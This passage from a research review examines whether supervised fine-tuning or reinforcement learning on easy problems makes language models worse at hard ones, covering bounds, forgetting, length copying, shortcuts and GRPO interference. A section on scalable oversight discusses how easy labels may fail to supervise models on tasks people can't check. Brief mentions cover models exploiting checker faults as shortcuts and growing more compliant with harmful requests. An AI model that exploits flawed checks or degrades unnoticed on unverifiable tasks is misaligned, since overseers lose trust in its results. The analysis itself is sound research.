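Solved examples in a prompt leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they can't do lasting damage. Hase and colleagues' QLoRA runs trained added parameters, but with very few updates. Kordi and colleagues updated every parameter, and both their study and Liu and colleagues' used many more updates. Hase and colleagues' comparison of methods suggests that light fine-tuning is usually as safe as prompting, except possibly on GSM8K, but we can't infer from it what hundreds of updates on the same easy questions would do.

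The number of examples could also matter because, as Liu and colleagues found, the best training difficulty rises as the training set grows. On their account, we would expect easy data to compare well with hard data when there are only 160 examples.

The form of the training answers may matter too. In the planning experiment in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, two methods trained only on easier problems. Plain SFT, which used final answers without reasoning, didn't improve results on hard problems, but SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model did.

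**Known or new skills.** If easy examples mainly draw out existing knowledge, they should help most when the model already has the skills that hard questions require. Llama 2's pretraining data probably included plenty of college science. The iGSM base model had trained on problems in that format with at most eight operations, but the test problems had up to 20. This explanation fits both results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test it. A direct test could teach only one of two copies of a model to solve the hard problems, then fine-tune both on the same easy ones.

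Easy training could also appear to help on hard tasks if the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. If a model has memorised a hard question and its answer, an easy example might be enough to prompt the right answer. Hase and colleagues couldn't check whether their models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

A model that scores badly before training for superficial reasons can gain a lot from almost any example. Across GSM8K problems of all difficulties, Llama 2 70B scored 4.8% with no solved examples and 56.2% with eight. Eight examples can't have taught it that much arithmetic, so much of the gain probably came from showing it how to set out a solution, which easy problems can do as well as hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested whether format explains the gains only on MMLU and StrategyQA, so their results don't rule this out for GSM8K.

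Kordi and colleagues started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. Such models have less to gain from seeing the format and more accuracy to lose. The choice of starting model may therefore explain part of the difference in results, but probably not all of it, because Hase and colleagues also tried a chat-tuned version of Llama 2 and describe their main finding as robust across model families and sizes.

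The evidence is strongest for the effect of the difficulty gap, because two studies varied it directly. Studies have only partly tested the effects of difficulty labels and training methods, and the other explanations are plausible but largely untested. Changing one of these features at a time, with the same model and dataset, could settle more of the disagreement.

### Could some losses come from stopping too soon?

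Some reported losses may be temporary. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on long maths solutions, scores in other areas often fell early in training and later recovered, a pattern they call "dip and recovery".

Early in training, the models' answers became much longer, and the models often kept pursuing approaches that weren't working. As scores recovered, the answers became shorter and the correct ones included more checking. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first imitates the length of the training solutions and only later learns the useful methods in them.

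Ren and colleagues found that repeating examples helped more than adding new ones when the number of updates was fixed. They compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000, using the same batch size and 640 updates for each. On a test of graduate-level science, the base model scored 44.1%, the model trained for one pass scored 46.8%, and the model trained for eight passes scored 59.9%.

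Scores didn't always recover, however. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model showed only small gains or losses on every test, even late in training. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality led to little or no recovery. Very long training at a high learning rate eventually lowered scores again. After training on long solutions, models became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

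Ren and colleagues have not shown that this pattern applies to difficulty, because they didn't train on easy problems alone or divide the results into difficulty tiers. The 14-billion-parameter model also improved on hard maths instead of getting worse. Its score on AIME, a difficult competition, rose from 14.7% to 48.0% after one pass through the training set and to 66.0% after eight. We therefore don't know whether a model that gets worse at hard problems after easy training would recover if the same training continued. There is some reason to doubt that Liu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model would, because it is close in size to the one that failed to recover in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

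### Supervising AI on tasks that people can't label

Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both asked how to train AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem. If models generalise well from easy tasks to hard ones, people could label only the tasks they understand and rely on the model to apply what it learns to the rest. Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight may be easier than researchers had thought.

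*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) approaches the same problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. These labels can cover hard tasks, but some are wrong, whereas easy-to-hard training uses reliable labels from easy tasks only.

More recent work gives reasons for caution about relying on easy labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on a model's activations for simple true and false statements, then used it to judge solutions to GSM8K problems. They made the task more realistic by adding misleading features, such as a character in the prompt who agreed with one of the solutions. The classifier performed worse when these features were prominent. Canavan and colleagues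 tested several methods, including some that used no labels, and none was reliable on any of their three kinds of challenge. These results suggest that easy labels may fail to specify what people want on harder tasks. They aren't evidence that easy training damages a model, because the classifier didn't alter the underlying model.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty: if nobody can evaluate the results of a task, nobody can directly measure whether training has transferred to it. Models are already good at some tasks without clear-cut answers, such as writing, but this doesn't necessarily show that training on checkable tasks transfers to tasks that are hard to check. People can judge writing fairly well, so the models may have learned it from direct feedback.

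All the experiments that compare easy and hard training avoid this problem by using hard questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably label, such as unsolved scientific problems. The same limit applies to detecting a loss, because an evaluator needs correct answers to calculate the gain over base on hard items. A model could therefore get worse at the tasks that people can't check while its scores on all the others improved. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists as an open question whether researchers can reliably estimate such errors without any labels.

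## Why would learning easy examples make a model worse at hard ones?

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on hard problems to the difference in difficulty between the training and test sets. They support this explanation with an upper bound on a fine-tuned model's average test loss. The bound helps explain why a gain on easy problems might not carry over to hard ones, but not why accuracy on hard ones would fall below the base model's. That drop must have some further cause, such as damage to abilities the base model already had, or habits that work only on easy problems.

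### The two-gap bound

The bound concerns token loss, not accuracy. It caps the test loss at the training loss plus one term for the in-distribution generalization gap and another for the extrapolation gap. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{test}}] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat R_S] + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{trained}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C\cdot\mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}}).$$

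| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R_{\text{test}}$ | Token loss averaged over the whole test distribution |
| $\hat R_S$ | Token loss averaged over the $n$ training examples |
| $C$ | The highest token loss that any example can have |
| $\delta$ | The accepted chance that an unlucky draw of training examples breaks the inequality |
| $\pi_{\text{base}}$, $\pi_{\text{trained}}$ | Probability distributions over the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning |
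| $D_{\text{train}}$, $D_{\text{test}}$ | The distributions of training and test examples |

Token loss has no natural maximum, because a probability can be as close to zero as you like, so we have to assume a maximum for the bound to hold.

The bound uses distributions over parameters because training is partly random. A different order of examples, for instance, would have produced a slightly different model. The expectations $\mathbb{E}$ average over these possible models. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution, and is zero if nothing has changed. If the distributions before and after fine-tuning are bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$ for every parameter, and their centres are a distance $d$ apart, the KL divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. A value of 1,000 means a distance of about $45\sigma$, but if 1.5 billion parameters share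 that movement equally, each shifts by only about a thousandth of $\sigma$.

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of examples. If 70% of training problems and 30% of test problems have at most five steps, the distance is at least 0.4. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no examples in common.

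If the KL divergence is 1,000, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, the middle term is about 0.32 for 5,000 training examples and 0.23 for 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the KL divergence, since the other quantities under the root add only about 32 to the 1,000. Liu and colleagues explain that the best training difficulty rises with the size of the training set because the middle term shrinks as $n$ grows, while the last term doesn't depend on $n$.

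### Why the bound holds

The proof has two steps. The first compares the training examples with new examples from the same distribution, using a theorem that David McAllester proved in 1998 for right-or-wrong losses and Andreas Maurer later extended. If we choose a distribution over models before seeing the training examples, those examples give a fair estimate of its loss. Training then shifts this distribution towards models that do well on those examples, and some of that success is luck. The theorem bounds how much is luck based on how far the distribution over models has moved, which gives the square-root term.

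The second step holds any one model fixed and replaces the training distribution with the test distribution. This moves a share of the probability equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions. Each example's loss lies between 0 and $C$, so the average loss can rise by at most $C$ times that share. Adding the results of the two steps gives the bound.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) states a similar bound with twice the total variation term and no KL term. Without the KL term, which accounts for how much the model has adapted to its training data, the bound can hold only for a model chosen without looking at the training examples. A model that has memorised its training set can have zero training loss and still fail on every new example, even when the training and test distributions match.

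### What the bound leaves open

In the iGSM experiment, the test problems were spread evenly over 19 levels, and each fine-tuned copy trained on one level. The other 18 levels make up 18/19 of the test and none of the training set, so the total variation distance is 18/19, or about 0.95. Adding the 0.32 from the example above gives a bound of $1.27C$, which is more than $C$, the highest possible loss. The bound therefore allows any result. With the same assumed KL divergence, it would take nearly 190,000 training examples for the bound to fall below $C$, even if the training loss were zero.

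The distance is also 18/19 whichever level the copy trained on. Total variation measures overlap, not similarity, so it treats a seven-operation problem as just as far from a six-operation training set as a twenty-operation problem. Liu and colleagues give a second version of the bound, which replaces this distance with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{test}}\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})/2}$. That quantity is infinite here because the test includes problems that the training distribution never produces. They recommend this version only for moderate shifts.

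So the bound's extrapolation term falls when the training data covers more difficulty levels, not simply when the problems are harder. Training evenly on problems with 2 to 6 operations gives a distance of 14/19, the same as training on 16 to 20, while training on 2 to 14 gives 6/19. This fits the suspicion that the six-operation training set did harm because it was narrow, not just because it was easy.

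The KL term doesn't settle the question either. The argument by Liu and colleagues works only if hard examples require larger changes to the model than easy ones. They acknowledge that the bound doesn't imply this and call their use of it "interpretive". They reason that a harder task may force the model to take in more new information, which is plausible but is an assumption added to the bound.

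Token loss can also rise without the model's answers getting worse. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on four business tasks for up to eight epochs. Token loss on new examples was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks, but the judged quality of the models' outputs held steady or improved.

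Most importantly, the bound doesn't compare the fine-tuned model's test results with the base model's. If a model had a separate set of parameters for each level of difficulty, fine-tuning it on six-operation problems would change only the parameters for that level. The mismatch would be as large as before and the gains would fail to transfer, but results at other levels wouldn't get worse. So mismatch can explain why gains fail to transfer, but to explain a loss, we need a way for training on easy problems to change what the model does on hard ones.

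### Overwriting what the model could already do

Real models use the same parameters for easy and hard problems. A toy model with three numbers shows how this sharing can do harm. Its output is $v \times a$ for an easy input and $v \times b$ for a hard one, with initial values $v = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. The right answers are 2 for the easy input and 3 for the hard one, so the model initially gets only the hard one right.

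If we now train it on the easy input alone, in small steps, $v$ and $a$ both rise to about 1.41 because they have equal influence on the output. Their product reaches 2, so the easy answer is now right, but the hard answer rises from 3 to 1.41 × 3, or about 4.24, even though training never changed $b$. If we hold $v$ fixed instead, $a$ rises to 2 and the hard answer stays at 3. The mismatch between the training example and the test is the same in both runs, but only the first run makes the hard answer worse.

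In a neural network, $a$ and $b$ correspond to features, the network's internal descriptions of its input, and $v$ corresponds to the later layers that use them. Fine-tuning can adjust the features and later layers so that they fit each other on the training inputs but no longer do on other inputs. Researchers call this feature distortion. It is a good candidate explanation for the loss on hard problems, but the iGSM and benchmark results aren't enough to tell whether it happened there.

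There is much better evidence that fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities. O'Neill and colleagues tested how well their models followed general instructions after training on 5,000 examples of a single task. In about half of their comparisons, scores fell as the number of epochs rose. One 8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. By the eighth epoch, training on one task had also lowered the average score on each of the other three by 0.05 to 0.44.

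Training only a small set of added parameters, as QLoRA does, caused about as much damage as full fine-tuning. The learning rate seemed to matter more. In a single pair of eight-epoch runs, the instruction-following score ended at 0.39 with a falling learning rate and 0.15 with a constant one, although token loss on the trained task was nearly the same. This suggests that a model can learn a task equally well with very different amounts of damage.

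More epochs had the opposite effect in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, where instruction following dipped and then rose above the base model's score. The number of epochs therefore doesn't determine the damage by itself. The two studies also trained on very different texts, with long reasoning about maths in one and finished business outputs in the other.

O'Neill and colleagues didn't sort their test items by difficulty, so their results show losses on other tasks, not on harder versions of the trained one. Applying those results to training on easy examples requires a further inference. Liu and colleagues are not entirely clear about whether easy training causes forgetting. They report it mainly in the copy of the model trained on very hard problems, but elsewhere they also mention catastrophic forgetting after training on overly easy data.

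Fine-tuning may also narrow the range of solutions a model tries, which can easily exclude the rare attempts that would solve a hard problem. In *POPE* (2026), SFT on correct solutions made a model's outputs much less varied, and after reinforcement learning the model solved fewer hard problems than one trained with the paper's own method. However, that experiment used hard problems for training, and narrowing isn't inevitable. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), several studies using pass@k found that SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve.

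### Copying the length and style of easy solutions

In SFT, a model usually learns to reproduce the marker that ends a solution along with the rest of the solution. If all the training solutions are a few lines long, the model may learn to stop after a few lines whatever the problem. This does no harm on easy problems, but a solution to a 14-operation problem that stops after six operations can't be right.

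Zhao and colleagues found behaviour like this in small models trained from scratch on letter puzzles. The puzzles used two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters. In the examples the researchers examined, the models added or dropped tokens so that their reasoning was the same length as in training.

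In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the mix of puzzles with different numbers of steps while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A larger share of one-step puzzles raised accuracy on one-step puzzles and lowered it on two-step ones. This resembles the pattern in iGSM, but the models also had less practice on two-step puzzles, which could explain the drop. They were also trained from scratch, so they had no earlier ability to lose. The researchers saw similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, but those models had answered such puzzles at random before fine-tuning, so they had no earlier ability to lose either.

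Training on short solutions doesn't always lower scores on hard problems. Ren and colleagues compared two sets of short solutions. One contained only the final summaries from long model-written solutions, all with verified answers. The other, NuminaMath, contained solutions of lower quality. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on the harder AIME24.

| Model | MATH500: base | Summaries | NuminaMath | AIME24: base | Summaries | NuminaMath |
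|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 82.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 17.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7% | 57.9% | 45.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Training on the summaries raised every score, while NuminaMath lowered them all. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences there are weak evidence, but the direction is consistent. The quality of the solutions seems to matter more than their length. However, these models had only been pretrained, so they may have had little habit of long reasoning to lose.

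In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train models on reasoning solutions they had shortened by deleting stretches where a model's confidence was low. The deletions removed over 90% of the phrases that signal self-correction, such as "Wait". The fine-tuned models did badly, with only 7 to 11 of 40 sampled answers right in the three settings for which they give a breakdown.

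The wrong answers were often extremely long. One model correctly worked out that the proper divisors of 284 add up to 220 and those of 220 add up to 284. It then alternated between the two facts until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. If the models had copied the length of their training text, their answers would have been too short. The deletions also left gaps in the reasoning, so this experiment is weak evidence about solutions that are short because the problem is easy.

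*ORION* (2025) reports a similar drop in accuracy after SFT on a compact, symbolic style of reasoning. Later reinforcement learning restored most of the accuracy while typically adding only a few hundred tokens to the answers, so a model can do well with short answers. *ORION* attributes the drop to the loss of words such as "wait" and "but", which a model uses when it stops to check and revise its work.

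A style of reasoning can lower a model's scores on hard problems without affecting its scores on easier ones. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned models on correct solutions from either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b to the same set of about 500,000 maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.0% on MATH500 with either set of solutions. On the harder AIME24, it scored 52.1% after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 64.5% after training on gpt-oss-120b's.

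DeepSeek-R1's solutions were longer and more often broke off to try another idea, and the models fine-tuned on them learned to do the same. Raising the limit on answer length from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens didn't close the gap. Training without the solutions that switched ideas the most raised scores by an average of 3.6 percentage points across five tests. Some of the contrast between the two tests may arise because MATH500 scores were already near the maximum, leaving little room for a difference. But the training problems were identical, so a mismatch in their difficulty can't explain the gap on AIME24.

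None of these experiments trained only on easy problems. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) found that giving moderately easy problems more weight makes a model's answers shorter but, as the title suggests, not necessarily worse.

### Errors that grow over many steps

Training on easy examples may make a model's later steps less reliable, so it can get a hard problem wrong even when its solution is the right length. Suppose a base model gets each operation right 95% of the time, so it solves 74% of six-operation problems and 49% of 14-operation ones. After training on six-operation problems, it gets each of the first six operations right 98% of the time but each later one only 88%, so it solves 89% of six-operation problems and 32% of 14-operation ones. Training on six-operation problems can't correct this weakness because they have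 no seventh operation.

*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed reasoning beyond the trained number of steps in a much simpler model, a stripped-down version of the attention mechanism that language models use. The model learns to imitate gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate little by little. Its training examples are runs with a limited number of steps, and at test time it repeats its learned step for longer than any of those runs.

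A model's errors can grow over the steps of a problem in two ways. In error accumulation, each step adds a new error that later steps don't correct, and the squared error eventually grows with the square of the number of steps. In error amplification, each step magnifies the errors before it, and the squared error grows exponentially. The damage can be slight at first, so a test on short problems may not reveal it.

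With enough short training runs, the model can avoid these failures because it learns the true step and can continue correctly past the length of those runs. But when each task has few data points, adding training runs can increase the error over many steps before reducing it. This is one way that more practice at short reasoning could damage long reasoning. The theory covers linear regression and a model with no earlier abilities, so it can only suggest what might happen in a language model.

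### Shortcuts that work only on easy problems

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on the training examples for the wrong reason. Shortcuts work more often on easy problems. In a two-step word problem with three numbers, a model can often succeed by using the numbers in the order they appear. A harder problem may contain irrelevant numbers or give the relevant ones in a different order. If fine-tuning makes the model rely more on the shortcut, the model may start to apply it to hard problems that it used to solve by a slower method.

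*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) gives an example from geometry. The test asks whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle with a given angle. In the misleading version, the question includes the words "right angle" even though the angle isn't 90 degrees. According to the paper, ordinary SFT teaches models to rely on this kind of surface cue and often makes the problem worse. In a set of easy exercises, the cue would nearly always be reliable, so training would not push the model to check the angle.

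*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested models on harder versions of the tasks they had trained on. Models trained only on final answers stayed strong on the original tasks but did much worse on tasks that required longer plans or combined more steps. Models trained on written reasoning did better on the harder versions and no worse on the original ones. The paper interprets the failure of the answer-only models as a sign that they had learned shortcuts. A simpler explanation may be that they couldn't carry out so many steps without writing them down.

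Comparing a model's steps with its answers gives more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to apply their two operations on letters in one order, then asked it to use the opposite order. All of its final answers were right, but none of its written reasoning was. The model had kept to the order it was trained on, and because the order doesn't affect the result, a test that scored only the answers would have missed the error.

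Training on easy examples doesn't necessarily produce shortcuts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes work in which models trained on chains of thought combined simple skills to solve more complex problems. Whether a model learns the skill or a shortcut probably depends on how often the shortcut gives wrong answers on the training set.

### Telling the causes apart

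No published study appears to have tested these explanations against one another in a model given supervised fine-tuning on easy problems alone, or to have reported such a model's answer lengths by difficulty tier. Evaluators could measure those lengths with almost no extra work, because they already have the answers they scored.

Measuring how fine-tuning changed a model's answer lengths requires the base model's lengths for comparison. In *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025), a reasoning model's answers grew longer as problems got harder, but *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models don't consistently write more on the hardest questions. So if a fine-tuned model's answers stop getting longer in the hardest tier, the base model's may have done the same.

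*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that answer length affected accuracy most on questions the base model solves some of the time, and hardly at all on the easiest and hardest questions. In that middle group, accuracy was highest when an answer was close to the average length of the model's correct answers, or slightly shorter, and it fell for answers that were much shorter or longer.

A change in answer length wouldn't prove that length caused the loss. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), fine-tuned models that gave longer answers were generally more accurate for two training sets. For a third, ordinary SFT produced the longest answers but was much less accurate than the other methods. To test whether length matters, an experimenter would have to vary it directly, which in iGSM could mean rewording the six-operation solutions to be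 as long as 14-operation ones without adding calculations. If the loss on hard problems then shrank, length would be at least part of the cause.

The explanations also predict different results on other tests. The table shows each explanation's predictions for an easy-trained model, compared with the base model.

| Cause | Where solutions to hard problems go wrong | Short problems on which the shortcut fails | Unrelated tasks with short answers |
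|---|---|---|---|
| Copying short solutions | They stop too early | Little change | Little change |
| Errors that grow | Mostly after the trained number of steps | Little change | Little change |
| Shortcuts | Wherever the shortcut gives a wrong step | Lower accuracy | Little change |
| Overwriting | Anywhere | Possibly lower accuracy | Lower accuracy |

A model could fit more than one row. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) also points out that long problems are more varied than short ones and rarer in real datasets. Generated problems such as iGSM's are therefore the best place to start, because a program can check every step and the experimenter controls everything besides length.

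Another test is to retrain the damaged model briefly on a few hard problems. A quick recovery would suggest that the ability had survived and the model had merely stopped using it. But models can also learn new skills quickly. Zhao and colleagues found that a model began to handle an unfamiliar combination of letter operations when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The experimenter should therefore also train a similar model that never had the ability, using the same hard problems, and compare how quickly the two improve.

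## Does reinforcement learning on easy problems have the same effect?

Reinforcement learning on easy problems can also make a model worse at hard ones, but the best-documented loss is on problems that the model used to solve once in a hundred attempts. After training on easy problems alone, it may almost never solve them. Its accuracy with a single answer has mostly held up or improved, even on fairly difficult tests.

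In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions instead of imitating given ones, as it does in SFT, and a program checks the final answers.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of these experiments use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each training problem, it works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
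2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. GRPO compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. GRPO limits the size of each change, and some versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

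Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Other groups of eight work out as follows:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
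| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

When the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested this on 190 problems that a small model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the remaining update came mostly from the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

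If the model solves a problem with probability $s$, a group of eight attempts contains both correct and incorrect answers with probability $1 - s^8 - (1-s)^8$. That is 99% for $s = 0.5$, 57% for $s = 0.1$ or $0.9$, and 8% for $s = 0.01$ or $0.99$. An easy problem therefore rarely changes the model once the model solves it reliably. SFT, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of the given solution even after the model can solve the problem.

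Developers often filter their training problems for this reason. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, recommends hard problems that the model solves only some of the time. It attributes most stalls in training to problems that were too easy or practically impossible, or to faults in the data or the checking program that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. The number of practically impossible problems can be large. According to *POPE*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the problems in one widely used maths collection, even with 32 attempts at each.

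### Losing solutions that were already rare

In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the easy problems in MATH, the hard ones, or the full training set. To sort the problems, they first trained a copy of the model on all 7,500 and measured its accuracy on each. They dropped the problems it never solved, so even the "hard" ones were solvable for the trained copy. The runs in the table lasted 512 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The scores are pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 answers is correct, with the change from the base model in brackets.

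| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| Easy | 66.38 (−2.39) | 49.18 (−4.73) | 92.47 (−1.84) |
| Hard | 69.87 (+1.10) | 52.98 (−0.93) | 94.51 (+0.20) |
| Full set | 67.87 (−0.90) | 48.83 (−5.08) | 93.24 (−1.07) |

Training on easy problems lowered coverage on all three tests, while training on hard ones left it roughly unchanged. But training on the full set also lowered coverage, and on Minerva the drop was slightly larger than with training on easy problems. With the full set as a control, easiness accounts for about 1.5 points of the loss on OlympiadBench, 0.8 on MATH-500 and none on Minerva.

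These differences are small, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat any training run with another random seed. On MATH-500, the fall after easy training is about nine problems, and the gain after hard training is one. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the hard problems and on the full set, but not on the easy ones. Training on the hard problems brought this model no clear gain, but it lowered coverage less than training on the full set did. Coverage fell by about 3 points on OlympiadBench and 2 on MATH-500 after hard training, compared with 11 and 8 after training on the full set.

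A fall in coverage differs from a fall in accuracy on hard items. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 20% to 35% of attempts and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. Its average single-answer accuracy rises from 10.5% to about 17.6%, but its average pass@128 falls from 86% to 56%.

The lost coverage probably comes from hard problems. If the base model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, its pass rate on that problem has to fall below 2% before pass@128 drops to 90%. Problems that the base model solved comfortably could therefore contribute only a little to the loss. This is an inference, because the scores after training on easy problems cover each test as a whole.

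Longer training on hard problems alone also made the model forget easy ones. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 and average accuracy on MATH-500 fell. Over the same period, the model solved more and more of the problems that the base model had never solved. Some of that apparent gain may come from regression to the mean, because they chose those problems based on the base model's failure to solve them. But training on the full set did not produce the same rise, which suggests that much of the gain was real.

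The researchers attribute these results to "primacy bias", a tendency to keep relying on whatever the model learned first. To test this, they pretrained a network on images of handwritten digits in which some digits were much more common than others, then trained it further with GRPO. Further training on the common digits reduced coverage. Training on the rare ones raised coverage at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common digits. Networks that began reinforcement learning from random parameters did not lose coverage in this way. In this experiment, though, "hard" means rare in the pretraining data rather than needing more steps.

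Nguyen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed language models' internal features much less than SFT did. If that holds generally, training on easy problems should overwrite less of a model's existing ability with GRPO than with SFT. However, they compared publicly available models that differed in the amount of training as well as the method.

### Interference between problems

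Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give a precise definition of interference, in which an update that helps with one problem hinders another. Let $p(x)$ be the model's chance of solving problem $x$, and let the gradient $\nabla p(x)$ be the direction of parameter change that raises this chance fastest. A small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the chance of solving another problem $x'$ by about

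$$\eta \, \nabla p(x) \cdot \nabla p(x').$$

Improving at one problem makes the model better at the other if the product of their gradients is positive, and worse if the product is negative.

Their toy model chooses between two answers, A and B. A is right for the easy problem and B for the hard one, but the model represents the two problems almost identically, as (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1). At first it is much more likely to choose A, so it solves the easy problem 86% of the time and the hard one 10%. Almost any change that makes A more likely for the easy problem also makes it more likely for the hard one. From these starting values, one step of size 5 on the easy problem alone raises success on that problem to about 92% and lowers success on the hard one to about 6%.

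This is the same pattern as the loss from SFT on easy data, but Barakat and colleagues study the opposite direction. They take a step to increase pass@10, which gives nearly all the weight to the hard problem. The step raises pass@10 from 83% to 95% and lowers average single-answer accuracy from 48% to 46%.

They also found interference in real language models. In one comparison, they took 464 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter model usually solved and 86 that it rarely solved. The easy problems made up most of the average gradient, and the gradients of the hard problems tended to point against it. An update that improved average performance would therefore tend to make the model worse at the hard problems.

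The measurement used only the model's final hidden layer. Gradients for hard problems are also difficult to estimate because the model gives so few correct answers to them. Chakma and colleagues found that gradient similarity was 2.3 times as high for easy problems as for supposedly unlearnable ones, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when they used the same number of correct answers for both. The model also improved on the supposedly unlearnable problems during training, about a third as fast as on the others.

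Barakat and colleagues' main training experiment again shows harm from emphasising hard problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to maximise pass@8, which gives hard problems more weight. Over five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points on average and pass@1 fell by 2.40. Easy and hard problems can each interfere with the other, so training on easy problems could lower scores on hard ones, but Barakat and colleagues did not train on easy problems alone.

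### Easy problems that slow down learning on hard ones

*POPE* comes closer to the question with an experiment on two problems, one easy and one hard. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it often earned no reward at first, but it learned quickly once it happened to find a correct answer. Adding an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably. The model soon mastered the easy problem, while its progress on the hard one stalled.

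A related easy problem did less harm, although it was about as easy for the base model as the unrelated one. The interference therefore depended on how the easy and hard problems were related as well as on their difficulty. The paper is inconsistent about whether the related problem helped. Its main text describes slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, but a figure caption describes slower learning.

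The paper also reports larger mixtures, built around 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The table gives pass@1 on those hard problems and on AIME 2025, which was not in the training set.

| Training problems | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57% | 48.13% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 49.58% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.22% | 57.19% |
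| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 61.88% |

Adding more easy problems reduced the gain on hard ones, but every mixture still left the model better at hard problems than it was before training. Part of the reduction may come from less practice, since hard problems made up only a fifth of the last mixture. The extra easy problems raised the AIME score by more than 12 points. In one of the mixing experiments, an "easy" problem was one that the base model solved only about 30% of the time.

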